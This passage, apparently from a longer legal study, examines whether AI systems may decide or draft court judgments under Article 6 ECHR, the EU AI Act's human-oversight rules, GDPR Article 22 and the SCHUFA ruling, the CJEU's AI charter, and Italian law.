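Górski's *Why a Human Court* (2023) rejects some lawyers' objection that a machine can never be independent because it depends on its programmers and its data. He argues that independence means nobody interferes with the decision, not that the decision is unrelated to the information behind it. Legal databases, upbringing and prejudice, he says, "program" human judges too. He adds that an expert can inspect a dataset but not a judge's mind. This last point is more convincing for a small system trained on published judgments than for a commercial language model whose developer keeps the training data secret.

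The more practical problem is who can alter the system. A judge with secure tenure can rule against the government without losing their job, whereas a ministry might retrain a machine whose rulings it disliked. In *Robot Judge and the Right to a Fair Trial*, Zaradkiewicz (2026), a judge of the Polish Supreme Court, cites the German scholar Anna Bernzen, who observed that an automatic system cannot retire but "can be switched off". Zaradkiewicz also endorses Lydia Wolff's proposal that only the legislature should be able to activate such a system or remove it from service. With such a rule and good technical security, a machine could perhaps be as well protected as a judge.

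The Court applies a subjective test of whether a judge was actually prejudiced and an objective test of whether the circumstances justify a legitimate doubt about the judge's impartiality. Strasbourg Observers (2026) reports that on 22 January 2026 the Court found a violation in a Belgian case, partly because a judge who sat in the Court of Cassation had already taken part in the trial. Machine judges could cause this problem on a large scale if a state used the same model at first instance and on appeal. Using different models would help, although two models trained on the same judgments may well share the same errors.

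Prejudice can also enter through the training data. In Paraskeva Todorova v. Bulgaria (2010), a national court had refused to suspend a Roma woman's prison sentence and had given her membership of a minority as a reason, so the discrimination was visible in the judgment. A model trained on such judgments might repeat the pattern while producing neutral reasons, and a defendant would then need statistics on many cases to expose it. Human judges hide prejudice too. *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6* (Stolper, 2026) describes a French project that used machine learning to compare asylum decisions and found that certain judges rejected most applications. France responded by making it a crime to profile individual judges. A machine's bias is a defect of design, since better data and independent audits could reduce it.

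For Górski, the real obstacle to an AI judge is the right to be heard. The Court requires a tribunal to examine the parties' submissions, arguments and evidence properly, and in 2023 he concluded that AI could not yet do this in complicated cases. He doubted that it could follow changing social standards, such as how much exaggeration the public tolerates in criticism. He also doubted that it could relate unpredictable pieces of evidence to one another, or recognise when the courts must step in because parliament and government have failed. He made an exception for undisputed invoices. These are all doubts about ability, and language models have improved a great deal since, so anyone who relies on his argument now would have to test it again.

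The way the Court checks this duty makes an argument from ability even weaker. The Strasbourg judges look at a national court's reasons and at the file to decide whether it properly examined an argument. In Cupiał v. Poland, for example, they found that the national courts had made no effort to analyse one of the applicant's allegations. A machine that answered every important argument convincingly would produce much the same reasons and file as a diligent judge. Anyone who maintains that it had still not heard the parties has to believe that a hearing requires a person who understands them.

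Zaradkiewicz comes close to this view when he writes that the parties must "be understood and feel understood". Zou and Lefley, in *Generative AI and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), reach a similar conclusion by using human dignity to give Article 6 a "thicker" reading. On that reading, which the Court has not adopted, a machine fails because it is a machine, however good its answers are.

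A tribunal must also give reasons. In Moreira Ferreira v. Portugal (no. 2), the Grand Chamber explained in 2017 that parties can expect a specific and explicit reply to the arguments that decide the outcome. Where Convention rights are at stake, the Court also checks whether the reasons are "automatic or stereotypical". Vytautas Mizaras, a judge of Lithuania's Constitutional Court, told the European Court of Human Rights seminar in 2025 that AI systems could not meaningfully justify their decisions, "at least for now". A current language model can write a specific reply to each argument within seconds. That reply may not reflect how the model reached its decision, but a human judge may also decide by instinct and look for reasons afterwards.

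In Taxquet v. Belgium (2010), the Grand Chamber accepted that a jury need not give reasons, provided that the accused can understand the verdict in other ways, for instance from precise questions put to the jurors. Jurors do not need legal training either. A machine might therefore know more law than a jury and give better reasons, but many people would still prefer the jury. This suggests that people accept human judgment for reasons other than performance. However, the Grand Chamber accepted verdicts without reasons because of the legal traditions of the states that have juries, so Taxquet does not establish that a tribunal must be human.

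Górski expects AI to make no difference to the public hearing, but Mizaras thinks an autonomous machine could not provide one, because there would be no courtroom and no judge to deliver the judgment in public. He seems to have in mind a program that processes case files out of public view. A state could instead install the machine in an open courtroom with a microphone and a loudspeaker, so this objection also depends on how the system is designed.

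### A human court only on appeal

The argument that Article 6 implies a human judge thus depends on reading "moral integrity" or "hearing" in a way that no machine could satisfy. Even if the Court accepted such a reading, a state would not have to provide a human at every stage. In Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium (1983), two doctors complained about disciplinary proceedings before their professional association. The Court held that either the body that decides first must satisfy Article 6, or its decision must be open to review by a court that satisfies Article 6 and has "full jurisdiction". Full jurisdiction means the court can re-examine both the facts and the law and overturn the decision.

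The Court applied similar reasoning to minor offences in 1984. In Öztürk v. Germany, an administrative authority had fined a driver 60 Deutschmarks for hitting a parked car. Germany classified this as a regulatory matter, but the Court treated it as a criminal charge under Article 6. It still allowed states to leave large numbers of minor offences, especially traffic offences, to administrative authorities, as long as the person can challenge the decision before a proper tribunal.

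This is the most serious difficulty for a general right to a human judge. The official who fined Öztürk was not independent and did not have to be, because a court could correct the fine. It is hard to see why a machine in the same position should face a stricter test. The reasoning also applies to large fines. In A. Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy (2011), the Court accepted a €6 million competition fine imposed by an administrative authority because the Italian courts had been able to review it fully.

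A later review that is too limited does not satisfy Article 6. In Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom, decided in 2006, a woman had applied late for housing benefit, and a review board did not believe her explanation. The board included councillors from the local council, which would have had to pay part of the benefit. The High Court could review the board's decision but could not rehear her evidence and decide for itself whether she was telling the truth, so the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. If a machine rejected the publisher's account of the emails, review by a court that checked only for legal errors would also be insufficient.

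A litigant must also be able to reach the reviewing court in practice. In Xavier Lucas v. France (2022), the online filing system had no suitable form for the applicant's request, so his lawyer filed on paper. The French Court of Cassation held that he should have filed electronically. The Strasbourg court considered this excessively formalistic and found a violation. A right to appeal to a human would be of little use if litigants could only file through software that could not register the appeal.

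An ordinary criminal court, by contrast, must itself satisfy Article 6 at first instance. In De Cubber v. Belgium (1984), a judge had investigated a defendant and then sat at his trial. Belgium argued that the appeal had put this right. The Court refused to extend the reasoning from Albert and Le Compte to ordinary criminal courts. An appeal court can sometimes repair a defect by quashing the judgment, but a state may not plan for a defective first trial and rely on the appeal to correct it.

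Assuming that a tribunal must be human, these cases would probably permit the following:

| Kind of case | Could a machine decide first? | Could its decision become final? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil claim | Yes, in a procedure outside the ordinary courts, if a human court can rehear facts and law; less certain if the machine replaces the first-instance court | Yes, if the losing party has a fair chance to go to court and does not use it, or if both sides freely agreed to the procedure |
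| Minor offence | Yes, in the role of the administrative authority | Yes, if the person understands the decision and chooses not to contest it |
| Serious criminal charge | No, because the trial court must itself satisfy Article 6 | No |

In the civil row, a state might be allowed to have a machine decide the €2,400 claim in an administrative office but not in the name of the local court, even if the software and the appeal were identical. This distinction is awkward, and the Court might be more flexible in civil cases, since De Cubber was a criminal case. But it makes some sense, because a claimant who has already reached a court can expect a real court to decide the claim. CEPEJ's prohibition of total automation also concerns only judicial decisions. It goes beyond the case law if it excludes an automated first decision in a civil court that a human would fully rehear on request.

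### Giving up the right by agreement

People can also waive their right to a court, as companies routinely do when they agree to arbitration, in which private arbitrators decide a dispute. The leading case is Mutu and Pechstein v. Switzerland (2018), brought by a footballer and a speed skater who had both lost before the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The Strasbourg court distinguished voluntary arbitration, where the waiver must be free, lawful and unequivocal, from compulsory arbitration, where the arbitral tribunal must itself offer the guarantees of Article 6.

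Pechstein had signed an arbitration clause, but the Court treated the arbitration as compulsory because she could not have competed professionally without it. Mutu had more choice, but he had not unequivocally given up his right to an independent and impartial tribunal, because he had challenged one of the arbitrators. The Court found the arbitral tribunal sufficiently independent but found a violation in Pechstein's case because she had asked for a public hearing and not received one.

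Two companies with similar bargaining power could probably agree to let a machine settle their disputes. A bank customer who has to accept such a clause to open an account would be closer to Pechstein's position, especially if all the banks used it. The clause would then be valid only if the machine satisfied Article 6, which again raises the question of whether a machine can be a tribunal.

A state might instead offer litigants a choice between a machine's judgment next week and a human's in three years. In Deweer v. Belgium (1980), the Court rejected a waiver made under pressure by a butcher who had paid a settlement because the authorities would otherwise have closed his shop. A long wait puts less pressure on a litigant, but Article 6 also guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. A state could hardly rely on its breach of that guarantee to get litigants to waive another.

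Consent carries less weight in serious criminal cases. A defendant may still give up a full trial by pleading guilty in exchange for a lower sentence. In Natsvlishvili and Togonidze v. Georgia (2014), the Court accepted such a bargain on condition that the defendant agreed to it voluntarily and with full knowledge, and that a court reviewed its content and fairness. A judge therefore remains involved even when the defendant contests nothing.

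Zaradkiewicz considers applying the arbitration model to "smart courts", which would decide only with the parties' consent. He also accepts machines making preliminary decisions that a human judge reviews at a party's request. He concludes that the Polish constitution, as currently understood, allows only human judges in the state courts, although it has no express provision to that effect.

He is stricter about what a judge may give up. Two companies may choose a machine arbitrator, but a state court judge may not agree to be bound by a system's results, because judicial independence exists for the sake of lawful decisions and is not the judge's personal privilege. This supports CEPEJ's rule better than an argument about pressure does, because it also covers a judge who willingly follows the software.

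### Calls for an explicit right

Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("the right to be judged by a human being"), argues that Article 6 already implies a human judge and that the law should now state this openly. The article appeared in 2026 in the same issue of a Polish law journal as those by Zaradkiewicz and Stolper. Farooqui proposes an additional protocol to the Convention, as well as national legislation, and sets six conditions for the use of AI in courts:

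- a human judge makes or confirms the final decision;
- the parties know about the AI and can understand its contribution;
- they can obtain a fresh human review;
- a law authorises the use, and a named judge answers for the result;
- independent tests show that the system is accurate and does not discriminate;
- the role of AI shrinks as the stakes rise.

Farooqui would not let parties waive the right to a human judge in state courts, but would let them choose an AI arbitrator in private arbitration, as long as a human court could still review the award.

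Farooqui's evidence that the right already exists is weaker than the proposal. He cites Górski for the view that an algorithmic court could never be truly independent, but Górski argues that AI judges need not be worse than humans in this respect. He also relies on a report to the UN General Assembly in which Margaret Satterthwaite, the special rapporteur on the independence of judges, wrote that the right to such a tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Her view carries some authority but does not bind the Strasbourg court. Farooqui also cites the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe, which demanded in 2021 that a right to a human judge "should be guaranteed" at all stages. That can be read as describing existing law or as asking to change it.

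In practice, the proposed right would also add less to existing case law than the word "right" suggests. Under the last of the six conditions, Farooqui would allow automated preliminary decisions in small claims if a human reviewed them on request. Albert and Le Compte arguably permits that already. A protocol would settle whether the reviewer has to be human, but only for the states that ratified it.

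### When a human judge is steered

A right to a judge who is not steered has firmer support in the case law, because the Court has often dealt with pressure on human judges. In Parlov-Tkalčić v. Croatia (2009), a litigant feared that the president of a court would influence the judges who heard her appeal. The Court stated that judges must be free from undue influence from within the judiciary as well as from outside, and that neither fellow judges nor a court president may give them directives or put pressure on them. But it found no violation, because the president's powers over the judges were too limited to threaten their independence.

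A court president who ordered judges to follow the software would clearly be giving such a directive. An order to justify every departure from the software is a less clear case, and the outcome would probably depend on what the president could do to a judge who refused. If departures affected a judge's promotion or workload, a violation would be likely. The Council of Europe warns in its handbook that judges may feel compelled to follow AI recommendations, particularly if they have to stand for re-election, as some Swiss cantonal judges may have to, or can be held personally liable for their decisions.

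Stolper applies the objective test of impartiality to these situations. Technical assistance does not in itself make a judge partial. But legitimate doubt may arise if the parties do not know that the court used AI, if the judge relies on it too heavily, or if nobody has independently tested the system. It may also arise if judges had no part in developing the system or have not learned its limits. Stolper considers a duty to follow the output, or to justify departing from it, a significant threat to both impartiality and independence. CEPEJ also bans requiring judges to justify such a departure.

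Stolper also explains why the judge's freedom to disagree is not enough. In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, because they were not legally required to follow its scores. In Stolper's view, guaranteeing that a judge keeps control of the decision does not ensure impartiality, since the system may still influence her indirectly.

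The Court's decisions on who writes a judgment may matter more for AI drafts. In Cerovšek and Božičnik v. Slovenia (2017), one judge had convicted and sentenced the applicants, but other judges who had not taken part in the trial wrote the reasons. The Court found a violation. In Iancu v. Romania (2021), it found no violation where an assistant judge who had attended the hearings and deliberations drafted the judgment, and the court's president signed it on behalf of a retired judge.

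A judgment written by AI falls between these two cases. The judge who heard the case adopts the text, which did not happen in Slovenia. But the software did not take part in the hearing as the Romanian assistant did, and at most it has a transcript. In Cutean v. Romania (2014), the Court held that transcripts could not make up for the fact that none of the judges who convicted the applicant had heard him or the witnesses. The reasons are still the judge's if she settles the result and the main reasons before the software writes anything, as CEPEJ's advisory board once proposed. But if she announces a verdict and then asks the software to find reasons for it, her position is uncomfortably close to the Slovenian case.

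Stolper draws another comparison with Kress v. France (2001), which concerned the Government Commissioner, an independent lawyer who gave France's highest administrative court an opinion on each case. The Court found a violation because the Commissioner then joined the judges in their private deliberations. A litigant who had just heard him argue against her could reasonably feel uneasy when he left the room with them. Stolper says the violation was that the parties could not comment on the opinion, but the Court rejected that complaint because they could send the judges a written reply.

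The actual ruling is an even better analogy for AI than Stolper's version of it. Letting the parties see and answer a system's assessment might not be enough if the judge keeps consulting the system while she decides. The comparison has limits, because a program does not argue for one side in open court. But if a program had produced an opinion against the publisher, the publisher might reasonably object to the judge continuing to use it in private.

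Under the objective test, litigants don't have to prove that the software changed the judge's mind, which they could rarely do. They still need to know that the court used it and for what. They would learn this through the right to disclosure in CEPEJ's guidelines, but a court can ignore soft law, and a litigant who never hears of the draft has no reason to complain.

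## European Union law: the AI Act, data protection and the Court of Justice's own charter

EU law applies even if a litigant never finds out about an AI draft. The AI Act imposes duties on providers, who develop the software, and on deployers, who use it, here mostly courts and justice ministries. Data protection law adds a rule on fully automated decisions. Neither has an article requiring a human judge, but the data protection rule may cover AI output that is binding only in practice.

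### Which court tools are high-risk

Point 8(a) of Annex III to the AI Act lists AI that assists judicial authorities as high-risk, along with similar systems used in arbitration and other out-of-court dispute resolution. Kiejnich-Kruk (2026), in *The AI Act*, mentions that Ultima Ratio, a Polish online arbitration court, is preparing a system that drafts awards with reasons. That system would probably be high-risk too.

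Under Article 6(3), a listed system is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It must also perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of finished human work, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work. A system that profiles people is never exempt.

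The European Commission, the EU's executive (and no relation of CEPEJ, despite the name), has published examples of how it would classify court software.

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts all or part of a judgment | Yes | It helps to interpret the facts and the law and to apply one to the other |
| Drafts payment orders or small-claims decisions | Yes | It is too close to the decision for any exemption |
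| Extracts facts from similar claims and groups them | Probably not | The work is preparatory |
| Does this, finds similar cases and suggests text for the decision | Yes | The combined output may influence the outcome |
| Builds a chronology from the evidence | No | It organises material without evaluating it |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts the draft does not address | No | It improves finished human work, provided it does not suggest the answers |

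If Lower Saxony's MAKI proposes decisions, it will therefore be high-risk, even if the part that extracts facts would be exempt on its own. StruKI, the German file-structuring assistant, is harder to classify. The Commission treats pure extraction as preparatory, but it says its lenient view of transcription software could change if a system also summarised or selected the key arguments.

The chronology example shows a weakness in the high-risk rules. If the tool leaves out the translation agency's email, a judge who relies on the chronology will award €500 too much. The Commission looks at what the provider intended the tool to do, and providers do not intend such omissions. A tool can therefore cause errors in a judge's fact-finding without being classed as high-risk.

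The tool in the table's last example checks a judgment the judge has already written. A judge who had overlooked the email and written a judgment for €2,400 could use it to discover the mistake. Because the tool is not subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties, software that checks a judge's decision is cheaper to build than software that proposes one. That favours the order of work CEPEJ's advisory board once recommended, in which the judge decides first.

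The AI Act classifies systems by intended purpose, which makes general chatbots hard to place because their developers do not build them for judges. Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk. A ministry that turned a commercial model into a drafting tool for its courts would probably take on those duties. It is much less clear whether a single judge would do so by pasting a case file into a chatbot.

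Providers classify their own systems. A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and register the system in an EU database. Kiejnich-Kruk warns that the burden of the high-risk duties tempts providers to classify their systems too low, and she wants national authorities to check these classifications. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reports that under the Commission's draft classification guidelines, open for consultation until June 2026, a system remains high-risk if the person placed between it and the decision cannot in fact overturn its output.

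### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, and to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system or to disregard, override or reverse its output. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) reproduces much of Article 14's text. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

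The power to disregard output under Article 14 is the closest binding counterpart to CEPEJ's paragraph 58, but it covers less, because it does not forbid a court to demand reasons from a judge who departs from a draft. A system with an override button and a compulsory comment box might comply, unless the box deterred so many judges from overriding the system that oversight was no longer effective. Awareness of automation bias is an even weaker protection, because a judge can know about the bias and still be affected by it. A provider could nevertheless argue that a warning on the screen is enough.

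Under Article 14(2), human oversight is meant to deal in particular with risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, which include accuracy and data quality. Fink, who wrote a 2026 commentary on Article 14, concludes in a podcast summarised by Leiden University (2026) that having a human in the loop is no excuse for relaxing the other safeguards, and that the human should not be the only protection against a disastrous decision.

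### A sentence in a recital

The Act's clearest statement about human judges is in Recital 61 of its preamble, which sets out the legislature's reasons, and no article repeats it. The recital states that AI may support judges but should not replace them, and that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

Recitals are not binding on their own, but they can help a court choose between two plausible readings of an article. They cannot create a prohibition that no article contains, because the Court of Justice held in Nilsson (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's actual provisions. Kiejnich-Kruk writes that systems which replace judges in deciding cases are "prohibited", but cites no article. Article 5, which lists the practices the AI Act bans, does not mention such systems. National constitutions may well prohibit them, but her statement is too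 strong as a description of the Act alone.

Recital 61 could still affect how courts read the word "assist" in point 8(a). On a literal reading, a machine that decides alone does not assist a judicial authority, so it would fall outside the high-risk list and face lighter rules than a drafting tool. The recital gives a court good grounds to reject that absurd result.

It is less likely to turn Article 14 into a duty to have a human approve every judgment. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The legislature could have required human confirmation of each output in courts too, but it did not. A person who monitored an automatic court and could stop it might therefore satisfy the wording of Article 14 without deciding any cases.

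Recital 61 justifies the high-risk classification by the risks of bias, error and opacity, all of which better technology could reduce. It gives no separate reason for the statement that the final decision must remain human. A later legislature that wanted to remove that statement would only need to argue that the technology had improved since 2024.

### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply to courts from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. The legislature explained that technical standards and the national bodies needed to assess compliance were behind schedule. The postponement covers Articles 14 and 26, as well as Article 27, which requires public bodies to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system.

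Some court systems will have longer to comply. If a system is already in use on 2 December 2027, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Assuming that courts count as public authorities, a drafting tool introduced in November 2027 could run for more than two and a half years without having to meet Article 14. Courts that hurry to introduce such tools would gain the most time, which fits poorly with CEPEJ's advice to introduce them slowly.

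Article 4 of the AI Act already applies. Since February 2025, it has required providers and deployers to address "AI literacy", meaning that staff understand the systems they use. The 2026 amendment softened this duty, so a court now has to take measures to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. This puts a court in a better position than before if it offers a good course but half its judges don't take it.

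Article 86 will matter more to litigants because it gives people adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. CEPEJ's paragraph 61 also provides for disclosure, but only as soft law. Because Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, it will have little practical effect on courts before December 2027.

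### Whether judges can oversee their own tools

In *Judges-in-the-loop?*, Banks (2026) concludes that overseeing AI systems is too big a task for judges alone. Banks examines an assumption courts might make, that the judge who receives an AI draft is also the overseer the AI Act requires. A judge "in the loop" reviews each output and decides whether to override, disregard or defer to it. Banks considers the professional responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases that judges bring to this work, and proposes involving them in oversight in another way that would protect judicial values and fundamental rights more reliably.

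Judges have advantages as overseers. They spend their careers testing other people's arguments, their secure tenure makes it easier to disagree with an employer's software, and they have to put their name to the result. However, their legal training does not teach them how a language model fails, and a judge with many pending cases has a strong motive to accept a draft that looks right.

Besides automation bias, researchers study selective adherence, in which people follow advice mainly when it fits what they already believe. A judge who distrusts small publishers might accept an AI draft against one with little checking, but examine a draft in its favour line by line. Her overrides would then look like independent judgment, although they came from prejudice.

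A single judge also sees too few cases to detect some faults. Suppose a drafting system overlooks agreed discounts in one claim out of fifty. A judge who catches this once will think it a slip, while somebody who compared a thousand drafts with the final judgments would recognise a defect. Kiejnich-Kruk interprets the Act as requiring a human "on the loop", who monitors the system, rather than one who helps produce each result. She also recommends replacing supervisors regularly, because people who watch automatic systems for long periods get tired and come to assume that nothing will go wrong.

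*From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) goes further and proposes dedicated oversight bodies, because judges may lack full control over the systems they use. Such a body would fill the gap in knowledge but create a problem for judicial independence. To find defects, it needs records of which drafts judges changed and why, and a court president could use the same records to exert the indirect pressure that CEPEJ wants to prevent. The records could leave out the judge's identity, though in a small court everyone might guess it. The body could tell a ministry to repair or withdraw the system, but it could not read the emails in the agency's file, which somebody still has to do in each case.

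### Decisions that a machine takes alone

Data protection law applied to automated decisions long before the AI Act. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, meaning one taken without real human involvement, if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards.

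Because of the last exception, the GDPR does not guarantee a human judge. Article 22 would allow a legislature to authorise automatic judgments in small civil claims if it provided safeguards. The article expressly requires a right to human intervention only for the contract and consent exceptions. Recital 71 extends this right to all three, so the human safeguard for an automatic judgment authorised by statute again depends largely on a recital.

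The GDPR protects human beings, so the small publisher could rely on it only if it were a sole trader rather than a company. The regulation applies to courts, but Article 55(3) prevents data protection authorities from supervising them when they act in their judicial capacity, so the publisher would have to raise any GDPR objection before the courts themselves.

Criminal cases fall under the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which member states must implement in national law. Article 11 requires them to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can again authorise exceptions, but it must provide at least a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception here, which is sensible because a suspect in a police station is in a poor position to refuse.

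France is stricter about courts. Article 47 of its data protection act provides that no court decision involving an assessment of a person's behaviour may be based on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of their personality. The core of the rule dates from 1978. Because the rule does not contain the word "solely", a French judge could not base a sentence on a computer's estimate of the defendant's character, even if she had considered it carefully and was free to reject it. The rule is narrow, though, and would not cover an AI draft about unpaid invoices, which does not evaluate anyone's personality.

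### The SCHUFA judgment

On 7 December 2023, in a case about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited organisations' ability to avoid Article 22 by letting a human take the last step. The word "solely" in the article seems to make this easy.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the result to banks and other businesses. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned a woman, OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the company to tell her what data it held and to erase some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined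 to intervene, OQ sued, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU answered yes, if the business that receives the score "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, perform or end a contract. There had to be a decision that rested solely on automated processing and significantly affected the person. SCHUFA clearly calculated the score automatically. The Court found that the score was also a decision, relying on Recital 71 to read the word broadly and on the Wiesbaden court's account of what banks did in practice. As Verfassungsblog (2023) explains, an insufficient score led "in almost all cases" to a refusal. The Court reached this conclusion even though the bank remained legally free to lend.

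The CJEU also wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to provide this information, and the bank could not provide it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, the National Law Review reports.

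### From a credit score to an AI draft

SCHUFA matters for courts because it gives legal weight to output that is binding in practice. Suppose that the judges of a local court sign nearly every AI-generated draft in payment claims without opening the file. On the CJEU's reasoning, the draft could be the real decision, even though the law leaves each judge free to reject it. The court would then need either a statute authorising the procedure and containing safeguards, or the litigant's explicit consent. The litigant could also demand information about the logic involved. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared AI systems that prepare decisions to credit agencies, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

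A national rule that AI drafts are not automated decisions, such as Spain's, could not settle whether Article 22 of the GDPR covers them, because EU law determines what Article 22 means. But the analogy between AI drafts and credit scores could fail in several ways.

The most important difference is that a judge must examine the parties' arguments and evidence and give reasons, whereas a bank may turn a customer away because of a number. If she reads the emails, forms her own view and then signs the draft because it is right, she has not drawn strongly on it. But this answer assumes a judge who does her duty, and the argument from SCHUFA concerns courts where judges have stopped doing it.

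It would also be hard to prove that the drafts had determined the results. "In almost all cases" sounds like an acceptance rate, which is not enough on its own. A litigant would also need figures on bad drafts, or on similar claims that judges decided without a draft, and courts do not publish them. The national court in SCHUFA described the habits of banks, but a court in this situation would have to describe the habits of judges, perhaps its own.

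The gap in legal protection may also be smaller. If the court runs the system itself, the litigant can ask the court how it works, and no other organisation can avoid answering by pointing to the court. The gap returns if a private supplier keeps the details secret and the judge knows as little about how the draft was produced as the bank knew about how the score was calculated.

Unlike a credit score, the draft in the agency's case evaluates a claim rather than a person. Article 22 covers automated processing "including profiling", which suggests that it also covers other processing. But Recital 71 describes the right as covering decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of somebody, and a court might rely on that wording to read the article more narrowly. The argument for applying Article 22 is therefore stronger for an AI recommendation on bail or early release, which depends on predicting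 a person's behaviour, than for a draft about invoices.

SCHUFA probably does not cover a judge who decides first and then has software write the text. It could well cover a mass procedure about individuals in which signing has become a formality, but even then it would require legislation and safeguards, not create an absolute right to a human judge. SCHUFA also makes it risky for a ministry to argue that a draft is harmless just because nobody has to follow it.

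### The charter of the Court of Justice

The CJEU also uses AI in its own work, including tools that assist its two courts, the Court of Justice and the General Court, in their judicial functions. Its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter*, adopted on 26 January 2026, sets out how it intends to do so. In judicial procedures humans "remain in full control", in particular the judges and the Advocates General, who give the Court independent opinions on cases. The institution may not entrust AI systems with decision-making responsibilities. Anyone who produces a document with AI remains accountable for it and cannot transfer that accountability to the system. The CJEU also promises to comply with the whole AI Act, as far as practicable, without waiting for the official dates.

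The CJEU's account of automation bias adds to CEPEJ's. The Court fears that over-reliance on AI could freeze the development of case law, reduce the attention paid to other legal systems and favour the dominance of certain legal cultures. These are serious dangers for a court that interprets one body of law for 27 countries, and they would remain even if AI stopped making mistakes. A model that perfectly predicted what the Court would have decided last year would be a poor guide to when the Court should change its case law, because it would reproduce the existing approach.

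The charter is less specific than the CEPEJ guidelines on how judges keep control. It does not give judges the right to opt out of AI suggestions or to depart from them without explanation, and it does not require the Court to tell the parties when it has used AI in their case. It does require users to check the accuracy and completeness of AI output every time and to report even simple doubts. The completeness requirement is useful because it covers omissions, such as a missing email, as well as invented citations.

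The charter's labelling rule does not ensure that judges know when their own staff have used AI. Staff must label AI-generated content that they pass on only if nobody has verified it. A legal assistant could therefore generate an analysis of the case with AI, check it and give it to the judge without a label. The judge would have full control over the text but would not know that its conclusion came from AI, and so would have no particular reason to guard against automation bias.

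## How Italy, Spain, England and Norway apply the rule

A publisher sued for €2,400 in Italy, Spain, England or Norway would have a human judge, and no law would oblige that judge to follow an AI draft. The rules differ on how the judge may use AI before signing the decision, and mainly on whether AI may write a draft before she has worked out her own reasons. Italy has a statute, Spain has a statute and an instruction that binds judges, England and Wales have guidance from the judiciary, and Norway was still consulting on its guidance in October 2026.

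### Italy reserves the decision

Italy's general AI law, Law 132 of 23 September 2025, came into force that October. Under Article 15, when judicial work involves AI, the magistrate always takes "every decision on the interpretation and application of the law", on "the assessment of facts and evidence" and on "the adoption of measures". These measures cover judgments, orders and decrees. In Italy "magistrate" means prosecutors as well as judges, so the article also applies to a prosecutor who uses AI to help decide whether to bring charges.

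The government's 2024 bill was stricter than the final article. It allowed AI in the courts "exclusively" for organising and simplifying judicial work and for legal research, which left little room for AI drafts of judgments. The final article lists the decisions that belong to the magistrate but does not limit AI to a list of permitted uses.

Article 15 therefore does not settle whether AI may write the reasons. A judge who decides on €1,900 and then has software write the text has made every reserved decision herself. A judge who asks for a draft first, reads it and signs it for €2,400 has also done so, at least formally. The publisher could argue that the software had already assessed the facts, because its draft left out the email about the €500 discount. But the same is true of any summary that leaves something out. If Article 15 banned every selection of facts by software, the ministry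 of justice would have almost nothing to regulate under the article's second paragraph, which gives it the task of regulating AI that simplifies judicial work.

The Italian constitution gives the rule a firmer basis than Law 132, which parliament could repeal by an ordinary vote. Article 101 makes judges subject only to the law, and Article 111 requires them to give reasons for every judicial measure. A statute that obliged judges to follow a program's output would probably conflict with Article 101, however accurate the program was.

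Italian critics focus on tools that shape a decision without replacing the judge. In his 2019 article *L'algoritmo incostituzionale*, the constitutional lawyer Andrea Simoncini argued that once an automatic tool enters a human decision-making process, it tends over time to capture the decision, more because it is convenient than because it is accurate. Article 15 does little to prevent this, because even if every judge in a court signed every draft unread, each decision would still formally be a magistrate's. A statute can hardly control how judges think, but it could regulate what makes it convenient to agree with the tool, such as when a draft appears and whether the judge has time to read the file.

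Until Italy has fully implemented the EU's AI Act, the ministry authorises all testing and use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the national AI authorities. This power was meant to be transitional, but the EU has postponed the main duties for court systems, which probably prolongs it. In the meantime, a member of the government decides which software may help judges with cases, including cases against the government.

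Italy's High Council of the Judiciary, which governs magistrates' careers, issued recommendations on 8 October 2025. It told magistrates to use only authorised systems for judicial work itself and to keep case data out of commercial chatbots. It accepted AI for auxiliary tasks such as searching legal literature, comparing documents and organising the office. It also appears to have allowed standardised drafts in simple matters that need little evaluation, which resembles CEPEJ's list of pilot projects.

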